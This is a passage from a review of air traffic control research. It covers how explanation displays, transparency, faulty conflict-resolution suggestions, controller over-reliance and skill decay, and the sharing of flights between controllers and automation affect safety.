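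Another European project, ARTIMATION, compared a plain solution with two explanations that were more elaborate. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested all three on 10 students about to finish training and 11 experts, most of them instructors and the rest former controllers.

The suggestions came from a genetic algorithm, which starts with many sets of flight paths, keeps mostly the better ones, and repeatedly combines and alters them. It scores each set by how long any conflicts last, how long the paths are and how many turns they require. The researchers showed its solutions in three ways:

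- The "black box" showed the proposed paths, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- The heat map added green areas where the aircraft could safely go and red areas where the algorithm had found conflicts.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and a last-chance solution in case the controller waited.

Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the solution for 30 to 60 seconds, and then drew the solution they would use themselves. On a five-point scale, the experts rated their understanding at 4.0 on average with the plain display, 3.5 with the heat map and 3.2 with the storyboard. The students' averages were 4.4, 4.1 and 3.7. Across both groups, the plain display was significantly easier to understand than the storyboard. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly between displays.

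All 11 experts preferred the plain display, mainly because it let them decide faster. Six of the students also preferred it, while three preferred the heat map and one preferred the storyboard. Those who liked the heat map said it let them find their own solution instead of pointing them to a single answer. Others complained that it covered important information on the radar screen.

This result counts against elaborate displays more than against explanation itself. The "black box" already showed what each aircraft should do, in what order, and how close the aircraft would come to each other. It also resembled tools the experts knew, whereas the other two displays were new to them and they had little time to practise. A clearer heat map, or a month of experience with it, might have changed the result.

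The experts' comments nevertheless support the rival hypothesis. Several were reluctant to accept a solution they hadn't thought of, because working out the software's plan could take time and make them fall behind the traffic. Some participants, mostly students, said a different solution made them doubt their own. An explanation might resolve that doubt, but only if the controller has time to read it.

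*Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes how the TAPAS project tried a similar idea in a more realistic setting. Spanish controllers worked simulated traffic in two high-altitude sectors near Madrid for three days, with another person playing the pilots. The software looked for conflicts up to 10 minutes ahead and ranked possible clearances. It showed the facts behind each conflict in a table with columns that controllers could hide, but didn't explain how it had chosen the clearances.

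The controllers said they needed only a few of these facts: which aircraft were in conflict, how soon, how close they would come, the best solution, and when the aircraft should return to its planned route. They preferred to see one solution by default and ask for others if they wanted them. A three-dimensional map of the conflict added little to what they could already see on the radar screen. They tended to accept even a solution they disagreed with if it solved the conflict.

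Valle and colleagues conclude that reliable solutions matter more to controllers than explanations, and that seeing a solution's effects builds more trust than seeing the reasons for it. This is plausible, but they relied on questionnaires, observation and discussion, and didn't compare the display with one that had less information. The controllers' willingness to accept solutions they disagreed with could mean that they were flexible or that they weren't checking carefully.

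Participants in both projects saw more use for detailed explanations in training. In TAPAS, they examined the explanations while learning how the software worked, but largely stopped once they understood its approach. Kent and colleagues also divided their displays for Agent Mallard between training and live use, with more detail in training. For example, a controller who learns in training that Mallard tries a level change before matching speeds doesn't need to read about it during every conflict.

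### Where more detail has helped

Experiments in other fields give more support to the original hypothesis. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments in safety-critical work, about half of them involving military tasks and only two in civil aviation. When people supervised software or responded to its proposals, more transparency tended to improve their awareness of the situation and their performance without adding workload. The results varied with the task and with how well designers had built the information into the main display.

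Several recent experiments have used the same task, in which participants choose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission, based on each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect it. Software recommends one vehicle, sometimes wrongly. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants given more detail were better at telling good advice from bad, made correct decisions faster and reported lower workload. Information about the software's confidence level didn't improve accuracy.

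In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated the effects of recommendations from those of supporting information. Recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate. Supporting information also made decisions faster and reduced workload, but it improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation. The researchers had expected it to help more without one.

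The effects differ between these experiments and the trials of air traffic control displays:

| Effect of more detail | Air traffic control trials | Other control tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | No clear gain in MAHALO, and a loss with ARTIMATION's storyboard | Awareness of the situation tended to improve |
| Speed | No significant change in MAHALO, though ARTIMATION's experts expected delays | Often faster |
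| Workload | No significant change in MAHALO | Usually the same or lower |
| Errors caught | Not tested in MAHALO or ARTIMATION | Often more, but some people agreed more with wrong advice |

One reason for the difference may be that the extra detail saves participants some calculation in the vehicle task. They have to adjust several scores for rain and other conditions and then weigh them against each other. The detailed display shows the software's calculation, so they can check it instead of doing it all themselves. Experienced controllers can already see much of what they need in the traffic. The vehicle task also has one correct answer, whereas controllers can reasonably disagree about whether to leave 7 miles or 10.

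The quality of the advice matters too. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) analysed 196 people who searched simulated buildings online with help from a robot that was right 70% of the time. Half of the buildings had gunmen, and participants chose light or heavy armour before each search. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but anyone in light armour who met gunmen lost another 20 seconds.

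When the robot reported no gunmen and recommended light armour, following its advice took an average of

0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds.

Ignoring the advice and wearing heavy armour took only 7 seconds. At the highest level of detail, participants also saw thermal images from inside the building. If the images always revealed the truth, the average time would fall to 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.2 seconds. Looking at them would be worthwhile if it took less than 2.8 seconds.

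In this task, more detail often made people trust the robot less, and their lower trust was justified. If a controller's software is nearly always right, checking the evidence would help much less per suggestion, because it would rarely change the decision. But one mistake in air traffic control can do far more harm than losing 20 seconds, so checking could still be worth the extra time even if errors are rare.

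### Detail on demand and detail that adapts

If most suggestions need no explanation, controllers could ask for one only when they want it. ARTIMATION's participants generally preferred this arrangement. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested it with the vehicle task in two experiments, the first with 73 students. The software recommended the wrong vehicle on 20% of missions. Each student completed 50 missions with low detail, 50 with high detail and 50 in which they could choose the level of detail.

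When participants could choose, they asked for high detail on 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult. Labelling a mission as high-risk didn't change how often they asked, even though mistakes on those missions cost them more of their bonus. Choosing the level of detail didn't make their decisions more accurate than having it fixed. Fixed high detail didn't improve accuracy over fixed low detail in this experiment, but it did when the researchers pooled these results with those of their earlier experiments.

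People may be poor judges of when they need an explanation. They ask for one when a decision feels hard, but the software can also be wrong when the decision looks easy, as with the right turn that would send B towards C.

The experimental setup favored detail on demand because the extra information appeared without delay and didn't clutter the screen. Controllers might ask for it less often if it covered part of the radar picture. They would also have less time to read it than a student handling a single mission.

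Software could instead offer an explanation when it predicts that the controller will disagree. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend that it then show why its solution is better than the controller's. This would require predicting what the controller prefers, which MAHALO's personal models couldn't do reliably. A simpler approach would be to wait until the controller starts to edit the suggestion. If they change B's turn from left to right, the display could immediately show the conflict with C. None of these trials tested that approach.

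Akash and colleagues used a model to adjust the level of detail automatically. The model estimated people's trust from whether they followed the advice, and their workload from how quickly they responded. It then chose the level of detail most likely to lead to correct, fast decisions. The researchers report that varying the detail this way can improve the joint performance of people and software.

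When workload was already high, medium detail was more likely than low detail to reduce it, perhaps because a bare recommendation left people unsure what to do. High detail was the most likely to keep workload high. A display for busy controllers should therefore remove the least useful information first and keep what they need to make a decision.

The same estimates would be hard to use in a control centre. In the model, people in the "low trust" state rejected the advice more than 99% of the time, so the estimate of trust was little more than a record of whether they had agreed. Controllers also reject suggestions and respond slowly for reasons unrelated to trust or workload.

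A display that changes by itself also creates confusion. If the triangle for C disappears when the sector gets busy, the controller has to work out whether C is no longer in the way or the software has hidden the triangle.

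## Whether controllers catch wrong suggestions

Neither MAHALO nor ARTIMATION tested whether controllers notice a wrong suggestion. To catch one, a controller needs some sign of the fault and has to look for it before the clearance goes out. Some faults are visible on an ordinary radar screen, but others are harder to see because they distort the display as much as the suggestion.

### How a suggestion goes wrong

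Bad input data can make a dangerous encounter look safe. Suppose the software tracks aircraft A through the positions that A broadcasts, and these lag 7.5 miles behind the real aircraft, an error as large as some found in field studies. The software then predicts that A will reach the crossing 56 seconds after B and that the two will pass 5.3 miles apart (7.5 × sin 45°). It therefore flags no conflict and suggests nothing, although the real aircraft are on course to collide.

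A prediction can be poor even when the aircraft positions are accurate. If A flies 30 knots slower than the software expects, B's 15-degree left turn leaves 6.0 miles between them instead of 7.4. An 11-degree turn leaves 3.9 miles, which breaches the separation minimum, instead of 5.4. Errors in predicted climb rate cause similar trouble. An aircraft that climbs 500 feet a minute more slowly than predicted is 2,000 feet below its predicted altitude after four minutes, which is twice the vertical minimum.

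The software may also overlook a third aircraft, such as C, or optimize for a goal that doesn't fit the situation, such as the shortest detour when the next sector needs the aircraft somewhere else. Borghini and colleagues scripted a different fault for the last eight minutes of their simulation in Toulouse. The conflict solver marked aircraft as managed but did nothing to solve the conflict.

| Fault | What the controller can see | What the display may hide |
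|---|---|---|
| A's reported position lags | A mismatch, if the radar picture and the software use different sources | The whole problem, if both use the same reports |
| A flies slower than predicted | A falling behind, but only by half a mile a minute | The speed that the software assumed |
| An aircraft climbs slowly | Its present level | The climb that the software assumed |
| The software overlooks C | C itself, on the radar picture | C's triangle, if the diagram uses the same list of aircraft |
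| The goal doesn't fit | Where the turn leads | What the software was trying to achieve |
| The software marks a conflict as managed but does nothing | Speeds and headings that don't change | The missing instruction |

A diagram or explanation based on the software's data can repeat the software's mistakes. For example, if an aircraft were missing from the data in Zou and colleagues' planner, the route would not account for it and the display would not show it.

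Filters that reduce clutter carry a similar risk. One of the tools in Toulouse removed some information about aircraft when the software classed them as irrelevant. If software wrongly classed C as irrelevant, it would both suggest the bad turn and make C less noticeable.

### When controllers stop looking

Controllers can miss a visible fault through over-reliance, loss of situation awareness or skill decay. A controller who over-relies on the software could find the fault but doesn't look for it. One who has lost situation awareness checks for faults but no longer knows the traffic well enough to judge the suggestion quickly. A controller whose skills have decayed judges less well than they used to, even with enough time and a clear understanding of the traffic.

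Experienced controllers, like novices, can rely too much on automation. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave fully qualified controllers a conflict aid in simulated traffic where pilots shared some of the decisions. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower workload with it. When it was inaccurate, they detected a particular conflict better without it.

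People seem to find it especially hard to notice what software has failed to flag. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays that were right 70%, 85% or 95% of the time. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, which at least show a person where to look. They caught fewer failures when workload was high. They also spread their attention almost equally over the displays and caught failures about equally well on each, so they hardly adjusted their checking to each display's reliability.

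Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, distinguished reliance on highlighting from reliance on automatic solutions. In their simulation, 192 people worked with one or both of two automated aids. One aid highlighted conflicts and near misses but left the person to resolve them, and the other resolved conflicts automatically. The automation failed only once for each person.

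| Aids available | What failed | Share of people who missed the failure, compared with the resolver-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Resolver only | Resolver | (baseline) |
| Highlighting and resolver | Resolver only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and resolver | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

When the highlighting still worked, people also detected the resolver's failure 23.6 seconds sooner. At the speeds in the crossing encounter, each aircraft would fly about 3 miles in that time.

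The last row is the most surprising, because people in that group had to resolve every conflict themselves. They stayed busy with the traffic but apparently relied on the highlighting to choose where to look. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) sums up a popular analogy as "the higher the tree, the harder it falls", meaning that automation that does more helps more when it works and does more harm when it fails. This experiment complicates the analogy, because the aid that did less led to the most missed failures.

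*Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* describes an experiment in which 24 participants performed better and had less workload with suggestions than without, even when the suggestions were unreliable. Half worked in medium traffic and half in heavy traffic. Each worked without suggestions, with reliable suggestions, and with unreliable suggestions that left either a short or a long time before a secondary conflict. (If aircraft B turned right to avoid A and this led to a conflict with C, the conflict with C would be secondary.) The suggestions didn't reduce participants' situation awareness. Participants trusted the unreliable software less, but depended on it just as much.

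This is compatible with Metzger and Parasuraman's result, because an aid can improve average performance while making people worse at handling its mistakes. For example, controllers might make a mistake in 10% of conflicts when they work alone. With an aid, they might make a mistake in 2% of conflicts where the suggestion is good and 40% where it is bad. If one suggestion in ten is bad, the overall rate falls to 5.8% (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40), even though controllers given a bad suggestion make mistakes four times as often as they would alone. An average over a whole run therefore can't show whether people catch wrong suggestions.

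### Slower recovery and a thinner picture of the traffic

Even people who notice a failure may need time to work out how to respond. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared a highlighting aid with an automatic resolver, each used by half of the 204 students. Over three 30-minute scenarios, the automation handled 24 conflicts correctly and failed on six.

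The students with the resolver fixed about as many of the failed conflicts as those with highlighting, but took 12.1 seconds longer. The delay is consistent with lower situation awareness, since the resolver gave them less reason to study the traffic. But Griffiths and colleagues didn't measure awareness directly, and over-reliance could also explain the delay.

The two experiments' results on highlighting seem to conflict. Bowden and colleagues found that many more people missed a failure of the highlighting than a failure of the resolver, while Griffiths and colleagues found no significant difference in how many failures people caught. One likely reason is that the students in the Griffiths experiment faced six failures and could learn to look beyond the highlighted aircraft, while people in the Bowden experiment faced only one.

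NASA's part-task studies measured awareness more directly. They isolated one part of a controller's job at a time, starting with conflict detection in March 2015 and then conflict resolution in May. In the May study, the screen hid all traffic until the software found a conflict.

In that study's combined results, controllers were quicker when they found conflicts themselves, but this advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers left out the 20-minute runs and analysed only the 60-minute ones. Mercer, Gabets and colleagues, in *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, report these averages:

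| Measure in the 60-minute runs | Software detects conflicts | Controller detects conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Clearances within 30 seconds, normal traffic | 52% | 51% |
| Clearances within 30 seconds, 20% more traffic | 49% | 59% |
| Average time to issue a clearance | 45 seconds | 68 seconds |
| Workload from 1 to 6, normal traffic | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Workload from 1 to 6, 20% more traffic | 2.1 | 3.1 |
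| Time to answer a question about the traffic correctly | 7.1 seconds | 6.1 seconds |

Clearances came sooner on average when the software detected the conflict, though the difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.088). Mercer and colleagues suggest that the controllers tired more in the longer runs when they also had to look for conflicts.

Every three minutes, after rating their workload, the controllers answered a yes-or-no question about the traffic. They got 70% to 78% right in every condition, with no significant difference between conditions. They took a second longer to answer when the software detected the conflicts, a small but significant delay.

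How controllers solved conflicts may matter more than how fast they solved them. In screen recordings, Mercer and colleagues saw that controllers who looked for conflicts themselves sometimes delayed a clearance to fit a larger plan. When the software showed them a conflict, they tended to fix it at once and seldom waited until less than 200 seconds remained. Mercer and colleagues call this "see and fix". A controller who works this way may know enough about the traffic to separate two aircraft, but not enough to notice that a turn that separates them will cause trouble with another aircraft later.

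Hiding the traffic also encouraged simple solutions. After a controller turned an aircraft, the conflict disappeared and the screen went dark again, so the controller couldn't see when to send the aircraft back to its route. Changing the aircraft's level avoided this problem. Controllers could switch the picture on by hand, but some found this cumbersome. No control centre would use such a screen, so the study probably exaggerates how much awareness controllers lose when software detects conflicts for them. It shows what controllers know about the traffic when software directs their attention, but because it had no planted faults, it doesn't show how often they would catch a bad suggestion.

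### Skill decay

There is much less direct evidence for skill decay. Borst, Visser and colleagues, in *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control Novices in Conflict Detection*, describe a fear in aviation that more intelligent support could erode controllers' hands-on skills and expertise. Trapsilawati, Li and Yisi list skill loss as a possible result of poor vigilance and lost situation awareness, but note that there is little research on conflict resolution in air traffic control, and even less on its human side.

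The fear of skill decay is reasonable, since people generally get worse at things they stop doing. But a controller can lose track of the traffic in five minutes without losing any skill, so slow responses after a failure don't demonstrate decay. To measure it, researchers would need to test the same controllers without suggestions before they began using a tool and again a year or more later, and compare them with colleagues who never had it. Trials of a few days are too short for this. Maastricht, which uses LORD every day, could at least compare controllers' unaided work over several years, though LORD might affect skills less than software that chooses the solution.

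### Faulty advice on a richer display

In some runs of the Delft experiment on matching triangles to aircraft, one aircraft's broadcast position lagged 7.5 miles behind its true position. The radar picture showed the true position, but the solution space diagram used the broadcast one, so an attentive person could spot the mismatch. The lag made three of the four suggestions in each of these runs wrong.

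All 16 participants knew that such errors could occur and had seen two during training, but they still accepted many of the wrong suggestions. Three rejected nearly all of the wrong suggestions they received, and two rejected none. The eight participants with highlighting rejected more than the others, but the difference was not significant.

The participants' spoken comments were a better measure of what they had noticed than the number of suggestions they accepted. In the more complex traffic, participants with highlighting were significantly more likely to name the faulty aircraft and explain what was wrong with its position (*p* = 0.046), but they didn't reject more suggestions. The simulator let participants control an aircraft only after the software had made a suggestion for it, so many clicked "accept" simply to gain control and then gave their own instruction. Counting accepted suggestions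 would therefore exaggerate how many faults they missed.

Controllers can make the wrong correction when a display shows a mismatch but not its cause. Some participants noticed a problem but thought the aircraft was to one side of its reported position, when it was actually ahead of that position. They judged the suggested turn safe but slightly too large or too small, so they accepted it, adjusted it and had to correct it again later.

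A display that adds different information may help controllers more than a second view of the same data. In *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control*, Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) combined imperfect suggestions with a display of the traffic's vertical positions. The suggestions and the display each improved performance and situation awareness, for both novices and professional controllers. A slow climb is easier to see from the side than on a radar picture, which shows altitude only as a number in a label.

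### One unsafe suggestion in 20 shifts

In all these experiments, the software failed much more often than a control centre would tolerate. If one suggestion in 1,000 were unsafe and a controller saw 50 suggestions per shift, an unsafe one would appear about once every 20 shifts. If unsafe suggestions appeared at random, 37% of controllers would see none in 20 shifts, and 5% would see none in 60.

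The students in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment saw six failures in 90 minutes. The controller in this example would need about 120 shifts to see as many. Someone who has seen 1,000 good suggestions in a row has much less reason to check the next one than someone who has just seen the software fail. Detection rates are therefore probably higher in simulations than in daily work.

Researchers could avoid this by planting failures at a realistic rate, but they would then need 20 shifts for each failure, or 2,000 shifts for 100 failures. Bowden and colleagues' method of one failure per person is more practical, but one failure per session is still more often than in real operations, and participants may suspect that something will go wrong.

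The rate at which controllers miss unsafe suggestions determines how much protection they provide:

| Unsafe suggestions that controllers miss | Suggestions that become unsafe clearances |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 |

Some of EUROCONTROL's controllers would tolerate one failure in 100,000. For this software to meet that standard, controllers would have to catch 99% of its unsafe suggestions, and none of the experiments comes close to showing that they could. The fact that a controller approves every clearance is little evidence that the software is safe to use. A developer would also need to measure how often controllers catch unsafe suggestions when these are rare enough that controllers don't expect them.

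If 300 controllers at a large centre each work 200 shifts a year, they will see 3 million suggestions, 3,000 of them unsafe. They will issue 300 of the unsafe ones if they miss 10%, and 1,500 if they miss half. Most of these clearances would probably not lead to a collision, because the controller can still correct them and alerts give some protection, but each one removes a layer of safety.

When unsafe suggestions are rare, careful controllers can also seem to refuse too much. Controller S, in the earlier example of 100 suggestions, refused 11% of the sound ones and 90% of the unsafe ones. If only one suggestion in 1,000 were unsafe, S would refuse about 123 sound suggestions for every unsafe one S refused. Seeing that nearly all these refusals were unnecessary, S or S's manager might conclude that S should refuse less.

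Assuming a steady rate of one in 1,000 is also too simple, because software tends to do worse in difficult conditions. *Conflict resolution in the case of convective weather cell circumvention* describes an algorithm that, in simulations, resolved 96% of conflicts between aircraft without weather constraints, 91% in heavy traffic with moderate weather, and 72% in heavy traffic with bad weather. Failing to resolve a conflict isn't the same as making an unsafe suggestion, but if unsafe suggestions also become more common in bad weather, a controller might see none for months and then several on one stormy afternoon, with little time to check them.

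### Checks, practice and manual control

A second program could test each suggestion before the controller sees it. If it stopped 90% of the unsafe ones, a controller would see one every 200 shifts instead of every 20. Controllers might then check less carefully. If they went from missing 10% of the unsafe suggestions they saw to missing 50%, unsafe clearances would fall only by half, from 1 in 10,000 suggestions to 1 in 20,000. Someone who looked only at the program's success rate would expect a 90% fall.

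The second program has to fail at different times from the first. Otherwise both will approve the same bad turn, as they would if both used A's lagging position. In Bowden and colleagues' results, adding highlighting to the resolver lowered the share of people who missed a failure by 8 points when only the resolver failed, but raised it by 15 points when both failed. As a rough estimate from those figures, highlighting is worth adding only if it also fails in fewer than about 35% of the resolver's failures (8 ÷ (8 + 15)). A check that uses different data, such as ground radar instead of broadcast positions, is more likely to meet that condition than a second calculation from the same data.

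Simulator practice can make up for how rarely controllers meet real failures. A controller who met five planted faults in a monthly simulator session would see 60 a year, compared with about ten real ones in 200 shifts. The Delft results suggest that the practice should teach people how to search, since warning them wasn't enough. Three participants discovered the quicker method of starting with the triangles, and two of them rejected most of the wrong suggestions. Three people are too few to prove anything, but the method would be easy to teach and test.

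Displays could also show controllers how uncertain a suggestion is. In 2014, Borst and colleagues developed a measure of how well a solution for two crossing aircraft withstands disturbances. A display using this measure would rate B's 15-degree turn as more robust than the 11-degree turn, because only the 15-degree turn would still work if A's speed were wrong by 30 knots. But software can only display uncertainty that its designers have included in its calculations. It could give a range for wind or rate of climb, but a turn towards an aircraft missing from its data would look robust. In the vehicle experiments, showing people the software's confidence didn't make their decisions more accurate either.

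Periods of manual control could help with awareness and skill, and some researchers want to time them automatically. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* explores using brain signals to decide when. Griffiths and colleagues looked for simpler warning signs by asking the students every three minutes to rate their workload, fatigue and trust from 1 to 10. For each point that a student's workload rating rose above their own average, they were 1.75 times less likely to fix a conflict that the automation had missed. For each point of fatigue above their average, they were 1.40 times less likely.

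Trust was a less consistent predictor of how students handled failures. In an earlier experiment by the same group, students responded to failures more slowly when their trust rose above its usual level. The 2025 experiment didn't reproduce that result, and across both aids, students whose trust had risen were more likely to fix the missed conflicts. A system that returned work to controllers whenever they reported high trust could therefore intervene at the wrong moments.

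The workload result is a reason to schedule manual control for quiet periods, when controllers have attention to spare. But quiet traffic gives them little practice at the problems they would face if the software failed during a busy period, so they would also need simulator sessions with heavy traffic and no suggestions.

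## Handing whole flights to the automation and taking them back

*Flight-Based Control Allocation* (De Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024) proposes giving the controller full control of some flights and software full control of the others. Controllers would then stay in practice all the time, rather than only during scheduled periods of manual control.

### Dividing flights instead of tasks

De Rooij and colleagues start from the repeated checking described earlier, in which a controller who approves suggestions has to redo much of the software's work. They compare it to supervising a trainee, where an experienced controller sits alongside and watches every decision. As long as somebody has to check the software, improving it gives the controller more to check and less to control, which makes boredom, lost awareness and skill decay more likely.

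If software handled an aircraft from entry to exit without asking for approval, the controller could spend the time saved on other flights. The controller would still do every part of the job, but for fewer aircraft. The idea builds on flight-centric control, a proposal to give each flight to one controller for its whole journey instead of passing it from sector to sector.

The obvious objection is that flights in the same sector interact. A conflict between a delegated flight and a manual one is called a mixed conflict, and a rough calculation shows how common these could be. Suppose software has a share *p* of the flights, chosen at random, and any two flights are equally likely to conflict. The share of conflicts that are mixed is then

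mixed conflicts = 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

| Flights delegated | Conflicts between two delegated flights | Mixed conflicts | Conflicts between two manual flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 78% | 61% | 34% | 5% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |

A controller who handed half of the flights to the automation would still have an aircraft in three-quarters of the conflicts. To halve that share, the controller would have to hand over about 79% of the flights. De Rooij and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend assigning flights that interact to the same party, whether controller or automation. The scheme therefore depends on how well those interactions can be predicted.

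The flights that are easiest to delegate already take little work. In *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022) describe a 1990s proposal to put problem-free flights in a separate group. It offered limited relief because controllers already paid those flights little attention. De Rooij and colleagues conclude that software also has to take flights that need instructions.

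### What six controllers delegated and what they kept

De Rooij and colleagues tested the idea with six working controllers from Maastricht. Each handled the same 95 minutes of simulated traffic in two combined sectors, with 104 flights in total and between 15 and 30 at a time. The software could only change flight levels. It solved conflicts between the flights assigned to it but left any conflict between one of its flights and one of the controller's to the controller, because it had no information about the controller's plans.

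As each flight approached, the colour of its label suggested who should have it. The controllers could ignore the colour, and could delegate a flight or take it back at any time with a click. Each controller had a different rule behind the colours, and nobody told them what it was:

| Controller | Flights that the colours suggested delegating | Flight time the controller delegated |
|---|---|---|
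| 1 | Those changing level by more than 2,000 feet | 77% |
| 2 | Those changing level by 2,000 feet or less | 85% |
| 3 | Those entering through the eastern sector, Jever | 60% |
| 4 | Those entering through the western sector, Delta | 88% |
| 5 | None | 80% |
| 6 | All | 77% |

Controllers 5 and 6 received opposite suggestions but delegated almost the same amount. Only controller 3 made a real effort to follow the colours, after noticing that the software was handling one sector alone. In the other sector, the colours suggested delegating nothing to the software, but this controller still delegated 46% of the flight time.

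The controllers mostly kept flights that were climbing, descending or close to other manual flights. The software handled 70% of the flights with the same entry and exit level for nearly their whole time in the sector, but only 50% of those that had to change level. Many flights moved between the controller and the software. A controller would handle a climb, wait until the aircraft was level and clear of conflicts, and then delegate the flight. One controller kept a slow, low-flying Beluga cargo aircraft throughout because traffic in the airspace just below might have affected it.

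The suggested allocations failed partly because they ignored these interactions. A rule based on level changes or sectors doesn't distinguish a level flight that is alone from one about to meet three others. The software also couldn't offer shortcuts, so controllers took flights back, sent them directly to a later point on their route, and then returned them. Of the flights that changed hands, 43% spent less than a minute with the controller. All six controllers said they would have delegated more if the software could have given these shortcuts.

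As a result, the controllers were responsible for only 23% of the flight time but gave 51% of the clearances. Their workload ratings were not significantly linked to the share of flights they delegated. For much of the work, they were again watching the software and stepping in, which de Rooij and colleagues had wanted to avoid.

The controllers' trust in this software was low after ten minutes of training and had largely recovered by the end. But the simulation had no wind, no radio calls and no pilot delays, and the researchers had programmed the software not to make mistakes. Only controller 4 thought of the arrangement as teamwork. After about an hour, the same controller redirected flights to "test" the automation, which the researchers thought might be a sign of boredom.

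### Keeping interacting flights together

De Rooij (2025), in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, first looked for a better way to choose which flights to hand to the automation. Fifteen controllers judged which aircraft on a still radar picture made a particular flight more complex. They largely agreed, mostly picking aircraft that shared some of that flight's levels and would come within about 10 miles of it. An allocation rule therefore might not need to copy each controller's habits.

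De Rooij then compared two rules with 14 Maastricht controllers in busy airspace over Belgium and Luxembourg. Each controller worked the same 25 minutes of traffic under both rules, and about half of the flights went to the software. This time the controllers couldn't change the allocation.

Under the simpler rule, the automation handled flights that changed level by less than 5,000 feet, along with arrivals and departures at Amsterdam. Under the other rule, both flights in an interacting pair went to the same side, either the controller or the automation. To find these pairs, the researchers simulated all the flights' expected paths beforehand and looked for aircraft that would come within 10 miles of each other.

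Nine of the 14 controllers preferred the second rule, two preferred the first and three had no preference. Controllers have a tool that predicts how close two aircraft will come, and they used it equally often under both rules. Under the simpler rule, they mostly used it to check mixed pairs. When interacting flights stayed together, they checked significantly fewer mixed pairs and more pairs of their own flights. This is good evidence that keeping interacting flights together did what de Rooij intended.

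The evidence for other benefits is weaker. The short-term conflict alert went off for eight controllers under the simpler rule and for none under the second rule. But the main cause was that the software repeatedly brought Amsterdam arrivals down later than an agreement with the neighbouring sector requires. Programming the software to follow that agreement might have prevented most of the alerts under either rule. Total flying distance hardly differed. Workload was significantly lower with the second rule only in the last five minutes, when controllers had 46% of the flights instead of 63%.

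A live system couldn't simulate the traffic with the same knowledge of what was coming. It would also have to deal with chains of interacting flights. In the earlier example, the westbound jet C passes about 6 miles from B and 9 miles from A, so a 10-mile limit puts all three in one group. Any other flight that passes within 10 miles of C joins the group too. In dense traffic, such chains could link most of the flights in the sector, and any division of them would then create mixed pairs.

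In *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator for a shared human-automation air traffic control*, Verkade (2026) built a program that assigns flights to the controller or the automation as they arrive. One minute before a flight enters the airspace, the program counts the other flights relevant to it. If there are five or more, the program assigns the flight to the controller. A second version also tries to limit interactions between controller-handled and automated flights.

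The most concrete example of the objection about interacting flights comes from Verkade's runs of the program without a controller. The second version produced more mixed interactions than the first. For 18 of the 70 flights it allocated, exactly half of the relevant aircraft were on each side, so neither choice helped.

Two professional controllers then tried both versions for 25 minutes each, although one run crashed after 21. They changed the allocation of 30% to 67% of the flights, depending on the run. Some of these changes were not disagreements, because both controllers also delegated flights after dealing with the difficult part. But one of them took flights back from the program within 80 seconds or not at all, which looks more like rejecting its choice. That controller fought the program's decisions and found the work hard, while the other adapted to them and found it easier. Two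 people are too few to show which reaction is typical, but both reported little trust in the program.

### What taking a flight back requires

Almost all the controllers in de Rooij's experiments said they should be able to take over any flight. Clicking to take over a flight is easier than catching up on what is happening with it. A controller who takes over a whole sector from a colleague gets a briefing of a minute or two on the traffic and any unfinished business, but a controller who takes back one flight from software gets no briefing unless the display provides it.

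First, the controller has to notice that the flight needs attention. All six controllers in the 2024 experiment said they paid less attention to delegated flights, even though they knew they were still responsible for them. One was surprised by a conflict alert because the delegated aircraft had come out of "a sea of blue aircraft" (blue was the software's colour). In de Rooij's later experiment, a delegated flight failed to climb as instructed, and a warning appeared in its label. Most of the controllers seemed surprised and couldn't immediately tell whether the software, the pilot or the simulator was at fault.

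Then the controller needs to know the software's plan and what it has already told the pilot. The 2024 display showed the clearances the software had sent but not what it would do next. All six controllers wanted to see at least where a climb or descent would begin and end. Several took flights back just before a descent to avoid being surprised by it. At Maastricht, when the second controller in a team sends a clearance by data link, the changed item in the label briefly turns magenta on the first controller's screen. De Rooij and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the same signal might be enough for most of the software's clearances. A controller who returned to the flight five minutes later would miss it, though, because the color change is brief.

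Clearances that the pilot hasn't yet acted on are more dangerous. In the crossing encounter, suppose software is controlling A and has just sent it a message to turn right by 15 degrees and pass behind B. The controller doesn't see the message, takes A back and turns B left by 15 degrees to pass behind A. Either turn alone would leave 7.4 miles between them. If both pilots comply at about the same time, the line that bisects the two headings doesn't move, so the aircraft are still on course to collide, now after about four minutes instead of five.

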